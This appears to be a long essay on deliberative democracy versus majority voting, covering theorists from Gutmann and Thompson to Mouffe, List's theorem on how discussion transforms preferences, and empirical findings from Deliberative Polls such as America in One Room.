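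The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson (2004) argue in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that the reasons given for a decision should appeal to principles that people looking for fair terms of cooperation couldn't reasonably reject. A purely procedural reason, such as "because the majority favors the war", is not enough. The people who must live with the decision also have to be able to understand the reasons. This rules out private revelation but allows expert advice, if the experts explain the basis for their conclusions and citizens have some independent ground for trusting them. The discussion aims at a decision that binds everyone for a time, but people must be able to challenge it later.

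Gutmann and Thompson's main example is the poor American debate before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They accept that probably no amount of discussion would have prevented the war. But the administration had publicly given reasons, including the claim that Saddam Hussein had or could soon have weapons of mass destruction. When this claim turned out to be false, critics could use it to question the decision. A government that had cited only its majority would have given them no such claim to check. This is close to Pettit's point about groups that can't answer for their decisions, though Gutmann and Thompson apply it to the people who lose as well as to those who appeal.

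Gutmann and Thompson also describe how Oregon rationed health care in the early 1990s for residents on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. A state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by costs and benefits, and placed capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list, which most observers considered an improvement. When legislators saw which treatments the budget would still exclude, they found more money. Gutmann and Thompson count this as a success for deliberation over aggregation, because cost-benefit analysis, like voting, combines preferences without requiring anyone to justify them. The case is weaker evidence against majority voting, because the original list came from a formula rather than a vote, and the legislature settled the remaining disagreement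 by majority vote.

### How a majority comes to be a majority

Theorists made similar complaints about deciding by counting votes long before anyone spoke of deliberative democracy. In *Democracy Not the Majority*, a 1918 chapter, the American writer Mary Parker Follett argued that adding up similar votes doesn't produce a political will. She thought even a unanimous vote might not express the will of the whole, because the voters might never have worked out a common purpose.

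The American philosopher John Dewey was more generous to voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, he criticized Henry Maine early on for describing democracy as the rule of the ignorant majority. Dewey replied that democracy involves more than who can vote and how many votes win. By 1927 he granted that majority rule by itself is as foolish as its critics claim, but he thought that it never operates by itself. People who expect a vote have to discuss, consult and persuade first, whereas people who rely on force do not. He quoted the politician Samuel Tilden, who had said that "the means by which a majority comes to be a majority" mattered more than the majority itself. Those means include the debate beforehand, the changes that a majority makes to meet the minority's objections, and the minority's knowledge that it may win next time.

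Dewey's argument narrows the complaint. All the objections from Manin to Gutmann and Thompson apply to a show of hands taken as soon as the meeting opens, but they may not apply to a vote that ends a serious campaign, and the prospect of the vote may be what made the campaign serious. How well real campaigns foster reasoned debate is a separate question, and Dewey himself thought that improving the conditions of public debate was his society's most urgent problem.

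### Who is to judge a preference?

Gutmann and Thompson concede that the usual ways of counting votes are less paternalistic than their own approach, because they don't involve judging what people want. Paternalism is a worry in the case of the woman with bad knees, who has told her neighbours that she likes the stairs. A neighbour who calls her preference adaptive has to claim to know better than she does what she would have wanted if the association had treated her better. Elster admits that he can't define autonomy, so the neighbour has no agreed test to support that claim. Elster also asks whether obliging citizens to take part in political discussion would be an unwarranted interference.

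*The ideology behind the notion of the deliberative transformation* (2026) makes this case most thoroughly among recent work. Yoram Gat, who is critical of elections, published the essay on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing political decision-makers by lottery. He starts from the principle that citizens are the most reliable judges of their own values and interests. People who know they lack information hold their opinions loosely and are ready to change them, but deliberative democrats, he argues, expect people to reject in discussion even what they strongly believed before it. If they do, either they were wrong about what their interests required or their interests changed. In both cases, they were unfit before deliberating to represent the people they would become.

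Gat thinks this leads to rule by an elite, perhaps a temporary one that manages everyone else until they meet its standards. He also suspects that deliberative democrats value discussion because they expect it to win the public over to their own opinions.

One reader, Pierre-Etienne, answered that Gat had confused two claims. The elitist conclusion is tempting if most people systematically misunderstand their own interests, but democracy is in no danger if some people are sometimes mistaken. In that case, it makes sense to prefer a procedure that lets people correct their own mistakes. Gat replied that if most people judge well most of the time, such corrections will be too rare to matter much. Gat thereby gave up the part of the original argument that treated changes of mind as undemocratic in principle, and the remaining dispute is about how many people change their minds and how much.

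Someone can believe that discussion improves opinions and still believe that earlier opinions count. The tenants' first vote was valid, and the association would have been right to buy the boiler. At the second meeting, the same eleven people had another hour to talk and then voted again, and nobody overruled them. Gat's charge applies more strongly to an institution that replaces the public's opinion with a better-informed one. If a whole town votes for a power plant and a hundred residents who attended a weekend of briefings oppose it, somebody has to decide whose opinion prevails, and whoever chose the briefings will have had some influence over the answer.

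The political scientist Claudia Landwehr gives a further reason for caution in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*. She points out that people use their preferences to judge how well things have turned out for them. If a speaker persuades the tenants that a cheaper boiler will keep them just as warm, they will find out next winter whether he was right. But if he persuades them that warmth doesn't matter, they no longer have the standard that would have shown them he was wrong. Landwehr concludes that manipulation is more dangerous the more basic the preference it changes. A deliberative democrat can accept this and still defend discussion, but has less reason to treat a dramatic change of values as a sign that the discussion went well.

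Dewey argued that the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Likewise, the woman on the fourth floor knows best what trouble her knees give her, and the meeting is there to compare remedies. Dividing the work this way avoids most of the paternalism, but it doesn't help with adaptive preferences, where people have stopped noticing the problem.

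### Who comes to the meeting

Elster worries about who can spare the time for discussion, which takes an evening or a weekend rather than the few minutes needed to vote. He considers two reasons for expecting people to take part in discussion before they vote. One is that it shows they care enough to give something up, but charging them money to vote would show this just as well. The better reason is that discussion improves their judgment, which might be enough if concern for politics were spread evenly through society. In practice, the people who meet a high threshold for participation come disproportionately from the privileged part of society. Elster thinks the result would be paternalism at best, and at worst a self-elected elite that spent its time on politics because it wanted power.

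The Oregon meetings were supposed to decide how to ration care for poor residents, but Gutmann and Thompson report that the poor people the policy would affect most were largely missing from them. A referendum might have produced a cruder ranking, but each of those residents would have had a vote.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont observes that a procedure can be deliberative without being democratic, and vice versa, so nobody can assume that a society will get more of both at once. In the worst case, it would have to choose between them. Organizers can reduce the problem by drawing participants by lot and paying them, but then most citizens take no part in the discussion.

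Rules about how people should talk may also favour some speakers. If tenants may appeal only to the good of the whole building, a confident member can present his own convenience as everybody's, while the woman with bad knees cannot simply say that she needs a lift. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that excluding self-interest from deliberation prevents people from understanding themselves and one another, and makes it almost impossible to reach even a roughly fair settlement of a real conflict. Deliberative democrats can take her advice and let people say openly what is good for them, but they then lose a step in the argument that Elster attributed to Habermas, because the rules of public debate no longer force people to speak for the common good.

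### Equal votes when disagreement lasts

Defenders of majority voting can also dispute the claim that it leaves the losers with only a vote count, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron did in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He describes politics as arising when people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. They disagree about justice as well as their interests, and many will go on disagreeing however long they talk. In his view, majority voting respects them in two ways. It doesn't require anyone to play down a sincere view for the sake of agreement, and it gives each person's view the greatest weight possible while giving everyone else's the same weight.

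If Waldron is right, there is nothing embarrassing about ending a discussion with a vote. The five tenants who lost had as much influence on the result as any five who won. If the association had required reasons that everyone could accept, someone would have had to decide which reasons qualified, and people would have disagreed about that too. Waldron points out that courts that overturn the decisions of elected legislatures settle their own disagreements by majority vote, because learned judges are still divided after exchanging arguments for months.

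The philosopher Thomas Christiano reaches a related conclusion in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People's judgments about justice tend to be biased towards their own interests and experience, and each person knows this about the others. They therefore need a way of deciding that visibly treats them as equals. An equal vote does this, since even a tenant who thinks the boiler a serious injustice can check that her ballot counted for as much as anyone's. Private assurances that the majority has weighed her interests carefully are much harder to check.

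Deliberative democrats have an answer, but it doesn't settle the argument. Gutmann and Thompson point out that majority rule also needs a moral defence. If it is better than minority rule, that must be because of values such as freedom and equality, and those values may also require people to justify what they impose on one another. Gutmann and Thompson add that simply counting existing preferences may reinforce whatever distribution of power produced them. Waldron and Christiano can accept much of this, since neither opposes discussion.

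They differ over the people who still disagree when the discussion ends. Gutmann and Thompson accept that in some conflicts, such as the one over abortion, none of the opposing views can reasonably be dismissed. The losers may understand the winners' reasons and still reject them, and more reasons of the same kind won't change that. Gutmann and Thompson ask the two sides to practise an "economy of moral disagreement" by justifying their positions in ways that minimize their differences and working together where they can. They also offer the losers respect and the chance to reopen the question. These are all worth having, but when the group has to act in the meantime, the losers' equal share in the vote seems to be a large part of why they should go along with the decision.

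### Mouffe's objection to consensus

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects agreement even as an ideal. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that conflict between groups is a permanent part of politics and that every consensus leaves somebody out. In her view, a consensus is a temporary settlement that reflects who held power when people reached it, even if it looks like the result of impartial reason. Calling it rational makes it harder to challenge, because anyone who objects appears unreasonable when they may simply be on the losing side.

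Mouffe wants democratic institutions to turn enemies into adversaries. Adversaries accept each other's right to fight for their views and share a commitment to liberty and equality, but disagree deeply about what these mean. She thinks politics needs strong feelings and real alternatives. If the main parties blur their differences in search of a sensible centre, people will look for something to fight about elsewhere, and may find it in nationalism or religion.

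Mouffe's objection is damaging to anyone who expects discussion to end in agreement and treats continued opposition as a failure. It is weaker against Gutmann and Thompson, who side with the deliberative democrats they call pluralists. Pluralists think that some disagreements are inherent in human life, that a government could eliminate them only by repression, and that deliberation should help people live with them. Elster also distrusts unanimity, since it may come from conformity, and says he would have more confidence in a democratic decision if a minority had voted against it. Mouffe would still object that even the pluralists exclude people when they decide which disagreements count as reasonable. That is true, but any democracy has to draw such a line, including hers, which admits only those who share the commitment to liberty and equality.

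Her argument does not favor majority voting either. If every settlement reflects power, so does a six-to-five vote. A vote does have a practical advantage, because the minutes record that five people were against, so nobody can pretend the question is closed.

### When time runs out

Elster raises the possibility that people might disagree permanently about the common good, but he does not pursue it because a simpler problem, limited time for discussion, is enough for his argument. Deadlines are often tightest when the question matters most, and unanimity will rarely emerge in the time available. He therefore concludes that changing preferences through discussion can supplement counting them but can never replace it.

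Gutmann and Thompson make the same concession but try to turn it into an advantage, since a theory that isn't tied to a single method of deciding can be used to criticize the results of any method. But everything May, Arrow and Gibbard proved about aggregation rules still applies to the final vote.

The political scientist James Fishkin, known for the Deliberative Poll, thinks that contrasting "deliberative" with "aggregative" democracy is a mistake. His poll surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. When the political scientist Henry Farrell took him to be defending consensus, Fishkin replied in Cato Unbound's *Dissensus on Consensus* that his polls deliberately avoid promoting agreement. Participants give their final opinions in confidential questionnaires or secret ballots, so that nobody feels pressure to join the majority, and their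 opinions do not consistently converge. He hopes that people will at least know what they are agreeing or disagreeing about. He therefore favours the mixed model, in which a vote follows the discussion.

Fishkin's position answers Elster's complaint about preferences more directly than it answers the complaint about legitimacy. A participant who fills in a questionnaire in private has heard the opposing arguments, but she doesn't have to tell the people she outvotes which of them persuaded her. They can demand reasons from her only during the discussion.

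## How reasoned exchange changes a preference

Discussion can change which option a voter prefers without changing her underlying goal. List gives the example of choosing between nuclear power and coal. Someone may prefer one because she thinks it pollutes less, then change her mind when she learns more about how each affects the environment. Her preference between the two technologies is a surface preference, because it depends on what she believes they will lead to. Her preference for a clean environment over a polluted one is fundamental, and does not change when she learns new facts about reactors and coal smoke.

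Suppose a voter wants whichever power plant would pollute less. A coal plant would certainly produce 50 units of pollution. A nuclear plant would produce none if its waste store is sound, 60 if the store leaks slowly, and 150 if it leaks badly. The voter puts the chances at 40%, 20% and 40%, so she expects 0.2 × 60 + 0.4 × 150 = 72 units from the nuclear plant and prefers coal. At a public meeting, a geologist convinces her that the rock under the site makes a bad leak impossible. She still thinks a sound store is twice as likely as a slow leak, so she now puts their chances at two thirds and one third. She still wants less pollution, but she now expects 20 units from the nuclear plant and therefore prefers it to coal.

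A preference can derive from a more basic one through several steps. Landwehr describes a woman who wants a long life, so she wants a healthy diet, which she thinks requires vitamins, which she seeks in fresh vegetables. If she learns that frozen vegetables contain more vitamins, she will buy those instead. If she learns that vitamins are harmful, she will avoid them, and if she learns that diet doesn't affect how long people live, she will stop worrying about it. Only her wish for a long life survives all three discoveries, because she doesn't derive it from anything else.

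### Four ways to change someone's mind

In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, Dryzek and List distinguished informational, argumentative, reflective and social aspects of deliberation. Discussion can change what people prefer through any of them.

The voter at the public meeting took the informational route. So did some of the tenants, who switched their preference to the roof after hearing that the boiler should last three more winters.

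Argument can change a preference without new facts. Nobody can think through everything their beliefs imply, so other people can point out consequences and contradictions they missed. Suppose a tenant opposes the lift because he thinks the association shouldn't pay for things only a few people use. A neighbour reminds him that he voted last year for a bicycle shed that three people use. He can drop the principle and reconsider the lift, or keep it and regret his vote for the shed. Discussion can also expose an ambiguity. Two tenants who both want "the most urgent repair" may find that one means whatever will break first and the other means whatever is doing most harm now.

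On the reflective route, people begin to treat a consideration they had been ignoring as relevant. List imagines judging policies only by their effect on his own budget and well-being, without considering distant strangers or the environment. He might know that the policies affect strangers but not treat this as a reason for or against a policy until a discussion draws his attention to it.

The social route depends on meeting the other people. A ground-floor tenant may have read his neighbour's letters about the lift every year and believed them. After an evening in the same room as her, he may start to treat her trouble with the stairs as partly his own problem.

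This last route is also the easiest to confuse with conformity. Elster worries that people will change their preferences because they see which way the majority is going. A secret ballot doesn't protect against this, because these people have changed their real preferences rather than hidden them. A conformist also can't assume that the majority had good reasons, because it may consist of other conformists, each of whom would have left it if there had been a minority to join.

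One remark can affect people in different ways. When the woman on the top floor described the water coming through her ceiling, some tenants learned that the roof leaked. Others had known about the leak but had not thought of it as a reason, and a few may simply have felt sorry for her. The seven-to-four vote doesn't show how many tenants were in each group.

### Why standard theory allows only new information

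Standard rational choice theory describes a person who has preferences over outcomes, assigns probabilities to states of the world, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Her preferences over fully described outcomes never change. Her beliefs change only through Bayesian conditioning, in which she rules out the possibilities that new information excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. The voter followed this rule exactly when she heard the geologist.

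The theory rules out the other three routes. It assumes that people already know everything their beliefs imply, so nobody could surprise the tenant by mentioning the bicycle shed. It also assumes that their preferences already reflect every feature of an outcome, so no reason could become newly relevant. Finally, it assumes that fundamental preferences don't change, so a man could not come to care about a neighbour whose situation he already understood.

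Landwehr argues that rational choice theory has more in common with deliberative democracy than people suppose. Anyone who wants to maximize utility has to revise their derived preferences whenever their beliefs about the usefulness of those preferences change, so rational choice requires a good deal of changing one's mind. She thinks only the most basic preference should stay stable.

List reviews two ways to relax the theory. The smaller change lets people revise their beliefs by Jeffrey conditioning, which adjusts their probabilities without ruling anything out. Someone who glimpses a damp patch in a badly lit stairwell might raise the chance of a leak from 50% to 70% without becoming certain of anything new. Someone who uses Jeffrey's rule can also replace the probabilities she started with, whereas a strict Bayesian can't learn that hers were wrong.

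The account of preferences that List developed with Franz Dietrich describes the larger change. In this account, a person's preferences depend on how he perceives the options and which reasons he recognizes. The tenant on the ground floor, for example, can either help to pay for a lift or keep his money. He prefers to keep the money if he considers only his service charge, but prefers the lift if he also considers whether his neighbour can leave her flat and gives this more weight. Even a complete description of both outcomes would not settle his preference, because his preference depends on which parts he treats as reasons.

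A defender of the standard theory could reply that the tenant cared about his neighbour all along and merely failed to think of her, which would be hard to disprove by watching him. But this reply gives up the assumption that people always have every relevant feature in view, and without that assumption discussion can do a lot by pointing out what they have overlooked. The reply also weakens Gat's charge that deliberative democrats consider ordinary citizens unfit to judge their own interests, because a man can be a good judge of what matters to him and still need to be reminded of it.

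### Speaking for the common good

None of the four routes leads to any particular kind of preference. A discussion could make the ground-floor tenant think more about his service charge as easily as about his neighbour. Expecting discussion to favour the common good also requires the two steps in Elster's reconstruction of Habermas: speakers have to appeal to the common good, and in time they come to care about it. Elster points out that if this succeeded, people would have better preferences and would also express them honestly, so strategic voting would no longer be a problem.

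His objection about convenient theories shows how a speaker can take the first step without the second. Suppose a tenant owns two flats on the top floor, which would be worth more with a lift. She tells the meeting that only a lift will keep families in the building, and that without them the association won't be able to afford any other repairs. The ban on selfish reasons doesn't affect her, because she hasn't given one. She may sincerely believe her theory, but it appealed to her partly because it makes the plan she profits from the only way to help everyone.

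Her neighbours can at least check the theory by asking how many families have left and why. Such theories are harder to check in national politics. Elster notes that social scientists disagree strongly about how societies work, so most groups can find a respectable theory that suits them. He also fears errors people make together more than errors they make separately. If each tenant votes selfishly, some of their biases may cancel out, but if the owner of the two flats persuades the whole meeting, everyone ends up biased in the same direction.

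### A theorem about changing minds

So far the question has been how one person changes her mind. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, studied discussion from the outside, as a function from the opinions people hold beforehand to the opinions they hold afterwards. Such a function can represent careful deliberation, but also indoctrination or the copying of a charismatic leader. List stated his theorem for yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions, and later restated it for preference orderings. In that version it has five conditions:

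- Universal domain: the discussion can start from any profile of preference orderings.
- Rationality afterwards: everyone ends with a proper ordering, without cycles.
- Consensus preservation: if everyone starts with the same complete ordering, they all keep it.
- Minimal relevance: each person's earlier ordering makes a difference to her later one in at least one case.
- Pairwise independence: what people prefer between two options afterwards depends only on what the members of the group preferred between those two beforehand.

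With two options, a group can meet all five conditions if everyone adopts the majority's preference. With more than two, only one procedure meets them all, and it leaves everyone's preferences unchanged.

The three tenants in Condorcet's cycle show why copying the majority no longer works. If each adopted the majority's preference on every pair, each would prefer the boiler to the roof, the roof to the lift, and the lift to the boiler. Each tenant would have replaced a consistent ranking with an inconsistent one.

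The proof uses results like Arrow's theorem. A tenant's later ordering may depend on everybody's earlier orderings, so the rule that produces it works like an aggregation rule, which turns many orderings into one. Suppose that everyone originally preferred the roof to the boiler. By independence, their views about the lift can't affect how she ranks these two, so she must rank them as she would if the whole group had agreed about everything. By consensus preservation, she then prefers the roof. Her rule therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators, so it must have a dictator, a fixed person whose earlier ordering she always adopts. If that were somebody else, her own earlier ordering would never matter, which minimal relevance rules out. The dictator must therefore be the tenant herself, which means that she always keeps her earlier ordering, and the same is true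 of every other tenant.

### Which condition to give up

Discussion does change people's minds, so at least one condition must be dropped. List considers each in turn. Without universal domain, members of a group could safely adopt the majority's opinions if their own were already similar enough to rule out cycles. But people often hold discussions because their opinions differ. Without minimal relevance, people could change their minds only by each adopting the views of a fixed opinion leader. Letting people suspend judgment on some questions helps even less, because each person would then gain no new opinions and keep only those of her own that everyone in some fixed peer group already shared.

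Consensus preservation seems harder to defend than List allows, since everyone in a group may have believed the same false leaflet. But dropping this condition achieves little, because the theorem still holds under slightly stronger assumptions about how the propositions are connected.

That leaves independence, which List recommends giving up. In a real discussion, people's views on one question affect how others treat their views on another. A tenant may learn that the people who most want the roof also rank the lift last. If she concludes that they don't care much about the older residents, she may discount what they tell her about the boiler. List calls this kind of communication holistic and compares it to scientific testing, where researchers can't test one hypothesis without relying on other hypotheses.

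One procedure that drops only the independence condition has two stages. The group first decides which orderings a reasonable person could hold, given the opinions its members started with. Each member then adopts the reasonable ordering closest to her own. If the tenants decide that nobody could reasonably put the roof last, someone who ranked the boiler first, the lift second and the roof third will move the roof above the lift.

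Giving up independence may let people gain by lying about their opinions. List's example is a panel of three climate experts who must judge whether emissions exceed a threshold, whether emissions above it would cause a certain amount of warming, and whether that warming will happen. Their opinions follow the same pattern as those of the three judges in the contract case.

| | Emissions above threshold? | Would that cause the warming? | Will the warming happen? |
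|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |

Suppose all three experts consider the questions from left to right and adopt the majority's original view on each, unless their earlier answers already settle it. They will accept that emissions are above the threshold and that this would cause the warming, so they will conclude that the warming will happen. Expert 2 thinks this conclusion is wrong. If he pretends to believe that emissions are below the threshold, the majority on that question changes, and his colleagues come to agree with him that the warming won't happen.

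Whoever sets the agenda has a similar power. If the panel starts with the last question, it will decide that the warming won't happen. It will then accept that emissions are above the threshold, and so it will have to deny that such emissions cause the warming.

In Elster's reconstruction of Habermas, reasoned discussion would improve preferences and make speakers honest "by one stroke". List's theorem shows that the discussion procedure can't guarantee honesty. A discussion in which opinions can change may still go well, but only if the participants don't exploit opportunities to mislead one another. Whether they do depends on their motives, and game theorists have studied what those motives are likely to be.

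The theorem is about functions, and it may not fully apply to real meetings. The engineer's report changed several tenants' votes but wasn't part of the profile of their original preferences. List accepts that later preferences may depend on people's information and reasons, or partly on chance. He adds that including more in the input doesn't automatically avoid the result, because a version of it also holds for judgments, which can cover people's reasons as well as their conclusions.

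### When people listen only to those close to them

In *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy*, Perote-Peña and Piggins (2013) model who persuades whom, which List's theorem doesn't describe, and add a vote at the end. They treat a preference ordering as a set of beliefs about which options are better for the group, and assume that one ordering is correct. There are three options, and at least one person starts with each of the six possible orderings.

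In Perote-Peña and Piggins's model, people talk only in groups whose members' orderings disagree on few enough pairs of options. The limit depends on a parameter called the persuasion cost. When the cost is infinite, people talk only to those who agree with them completely. At the intermediate cost, members of a group can disagree about one pair, and at the low cost about two. Whenever some members of a group rank a pair correctly and others don't, the others change their minds. New groups then form, and this repeats until no group contains any disagreement. Then everyone votes.

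The vote uses a scoring rule that gives one point to each voter's first choice, none to the last, and a fixed amount between zero and one to the second. If a second place earns nothing, the rule is plurality voting. If it earns half a point, the result is the same as under the Borda count. If it earns a full point, the rule is called antiplurality, and the option that the fewest people rank last wins.

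At an infinite cost, nobody changes their mind, and no scoring rule can guarantee the correct choice. At the low cost, everyone ends up with the correct ordering, and any scoring rule except antiplurality picks the best option.

In the intermediate case, suppose the roof is really the best choice, the boiler second and the lift worst. Of eleven tenants, seven initially favour the lift, and the other four each hold a different one of the remaining orderings. Tenants with the same favourite talk to each other first.

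- Those who favour the roof disagree only about the boiler and the lift, and settle on roof, boiler, lift.
- Those who favour the boiler settle on boiler, roof, lift.
- Those who favour the lift settle on lift, roof, boiler.

Next, people who agree on the worst option talk to each other. The first four tenants all rank the lift last, and they settle on the correct ordering. The seven who favour the lift now disagree with them on two pairs of options, which is too much disagreement for the two groups to talk, so the discussion ends.

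Plurality voting then chooses the lift by seven to four, and so would a simple majority vote between the lift and the roof. A majority of the tenants still prefers the worst option, even though whoever was right won every argument. Antiplurality chooses the roof, because nobody ranks it last. Perote-Peña and Piggins prove that this combination is the only one that always works at the intermediate cost: people who share a favourite talk first, then people who share a least favourite, and then the group votes by antiplurality. If the two rounds are swapped, some people may end up ranking the best option last, and then no scoring rule is guaranteed to choose it.

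The example also shows what it means to give up independence. A tenant who ranked the roof first, the lift second and the boiler third initially preferred the lift to the boiler, as did everyone who ranked the lift first and the boiler last. Unlike them, he changed his mind about this pair, because his favourite put him in a group with someone who could correct him.

Perote-Peña and Piggins made assumptions that favour deliberation: everyone is sincere, a true belief always beats a false one, and the number of people who hold each view makes no difference. The good results depend heavily on these assumptions, and at the intermediate cost they also depend on an organizer who decides who talks to whom and in what order. The bad results are more informative because a group can vote for the worst option even under these favourable assumptions. Better arguments alone therefore won't prevent this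 in a real town where people listen only to those who nearly agree with them.

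## What experiments with organized discussion have found

In Perote-Peña and Piggins's model, the person with the true belief always wins the argument. Real people can ignore a good argument or accept a bad one, so only observation can show how discussion affects them. Most researchers who study this ask people for their opinions before and after an organized discussion. The more careful ones also compare the change with any change among people who took no part.

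### How a Deliberative Poll works

Fishkin and various colleagues have run Deliberative Polls since 1994. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The materials give arguments for and against each proposal.
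2. The organizers survey a random sample of the public, who have not yet seen the materials.
3. The sample meets in one place, usually for a long weekend. The organizers assign people at random to small groups, each with a moderator who tries to get every argument in the briefing discussed and gives no hint of his or her own views.
4. Each small group agrees on questions and puts them to panels of experts with opposing views, in sessions that everyone attends.
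5. At the end, the participants answer the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires at about the same times, without the briefing or the discussion.

The control group is needed because opinions can change for reasons other than the discussion. If support for Burley's power plant rose ten points among participants over a weekend of discussion, but a blackout that weekend had raised it ten points across town, the discussion would have contributed nothing to the rise.

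Other kinds of mini-public ask for a joint recommendation. A citizens' jury has up to two dozen members, who try to reach a consensus, and a citizens' assembly is larger and meets over several weekends. Participants in a Deliberative Poll never vote, even by a show of hands, and they need to agree only on which questions to ask the experts.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, shortly before the American presidential primaries, 526 registered voters from around the country met in Dallas for a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. All but three stayed to the end. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

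Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as showing extreme partisan polarization. On each, at least 15% of Republicans started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats at the other, and most members of each party who took a position leaned towards their party's end.

Fishkin and colleagues predicted that discussion would bring the parties closer together. They thought that people care more about getting things right when they have to explain their views to others, and that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's arguments. There was also reason to expect that discussion would drive the parties further apart, because psychologists have found that partisans pick holes in unwelcome arguments and accept welcome ones without much thought. The table shows the average ratings on six of the 26 proposals.

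| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.30 | 2.39 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 7.90 | 5.32 | 3.30 | 2.44 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 | 6.15 | 7.16 | 8.56 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 | 2.57 | 8.31 | 6.34 |
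| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.68 | 1.35 | 6.82 | 3.51 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.50 | 2.96 | 8.10 | 7.94 |

Some of these shifts were very large. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79% to 40%. Support for the bond among Democrats fell from 62% to 21%, even though one of their presidential candidates had made it a centrepiece of his campaign. The control group hardly changed its opinions.

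The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 20 proposals as significant cases of depolarization relative to the control group. Their definition is a little generous, because it includes any proposal on which both parties end up on the same side, however far apart they are. The trade agreement, which both parties moved towards, qualifies on this ground even though the gap between them didn't shrink significantly. The gap on the Green New Deal grew slightly. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were less polarized to begin with.

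People who first rated a proposal 0 or 10 could only keep their rating or move inwards, so some of their moderation might have happened without the discussion. The control group helps account for this, because its members at the ends of the scale faced the same limit. On all 26 proposals, the gap between the two extremes narrowed significantly more among the participants than in the control group.

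On immigration, most of the change came from Republicans, but on several economic proposals Democrats gave up positions that their party had been promoting, partly because they worried about the national debt. Briefing materials with a simple left-wing slant wouldn't have produced this pattern. Materials that favoured the left on immigration and the right on spending could have, so it matters who sits on the advisory committee.

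The participants also came to dislike each other's parties less. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings stayed at about 20. Fishkin and colleagues explain this with the contact hypothesis, an old idea in psychology that prejudice declines when members of hostile groups meet as equals and work on a common task. In Dallas, the common task was writing questions for the experts. Partisans who had given the most extreme answers generally warmed the most, but they also started with the coldest feelings and so had the most room to warm.

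### A year later

The organizers surveyed both groups again in 2020. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into one score running from liberal to conservative. By July 2020, ten months after Dallas, the participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions. The researchers found no lasting effect on policy opinions after accounting for changes in the control group.

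Fishkin and colleagues say that this doesn't matter if the purpose is to consult the public, because a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news. This is reasonable, but suppose that Aldham builds a plant because a sample of its residents favoured one after a weekend of discussion, and ten months later the same residents oppose it. They may have forgotten good reasons, or they may have got over the weekend's unusual enthusiasm. The surveys can't show which, so the town would have to decide whether to treat the residents' opinions at the end of the weekend or their opinions ten months later as their considered preferences.

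In October 2020, however, people who had taken part in the Dallas discussions intended to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The difference is surprising because political scientists generally find votes harder to change than opinions about policy.

Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference in votes to what they call a civic awakening. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. Ten months after the event, more of them also knew which party controlled each house of Congress, though they had not discussed this. The difference in votes was concentrated among people with middling policy scores, particularly those without a college degree.

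The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The two groups lost members at similar rates and of similar kinds, and both judged the government's response to the pandemic in much the same way. But the statistical method that connects the awakening to the votes assumes that no unmeasured trait affected both, which nobody can fully check. The result also comes from one event before one election, so it would be unwise to expect a 25-point difference the next time.

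More recent polls have used the same design. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* announces the results of a later event in the same series, where 175 registered voters met in Philadelphia to consider 65 proposals. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25% to 50%, and support for military aid to Taiwan if China invaded rose from 35% to 69%. Support for free college tuition fell from 59% to 47%. The exact numbers are less reliable than those from Dallas because the announcement doesn't compare them with a control group and the samples are small once the 175 people are split by party. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that did include control groups, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals for regulating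 AI systems.

### Which part of the weekend changes minds

Participants in a Deliberative Poll read a briefing, talk to their families about it, discuss it with strangers, question experts, and chat over dinner. Comparing them with a control group shows the combined effect of these activities, but not how much of it was due to the discussion.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, separated some of these influences in a poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 133 participants considered whether to expand the regional airport and whether towns should share the property taxes they collected from new businesses. Everybody received briefing materials on both questions. On Saturday morning, half the small groups discussed the airport and the other half discussed tax sharing, and in the afternoon they swapped. Participants filled in a questionnaire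 before the event, at midday on Saturday, and after the event.

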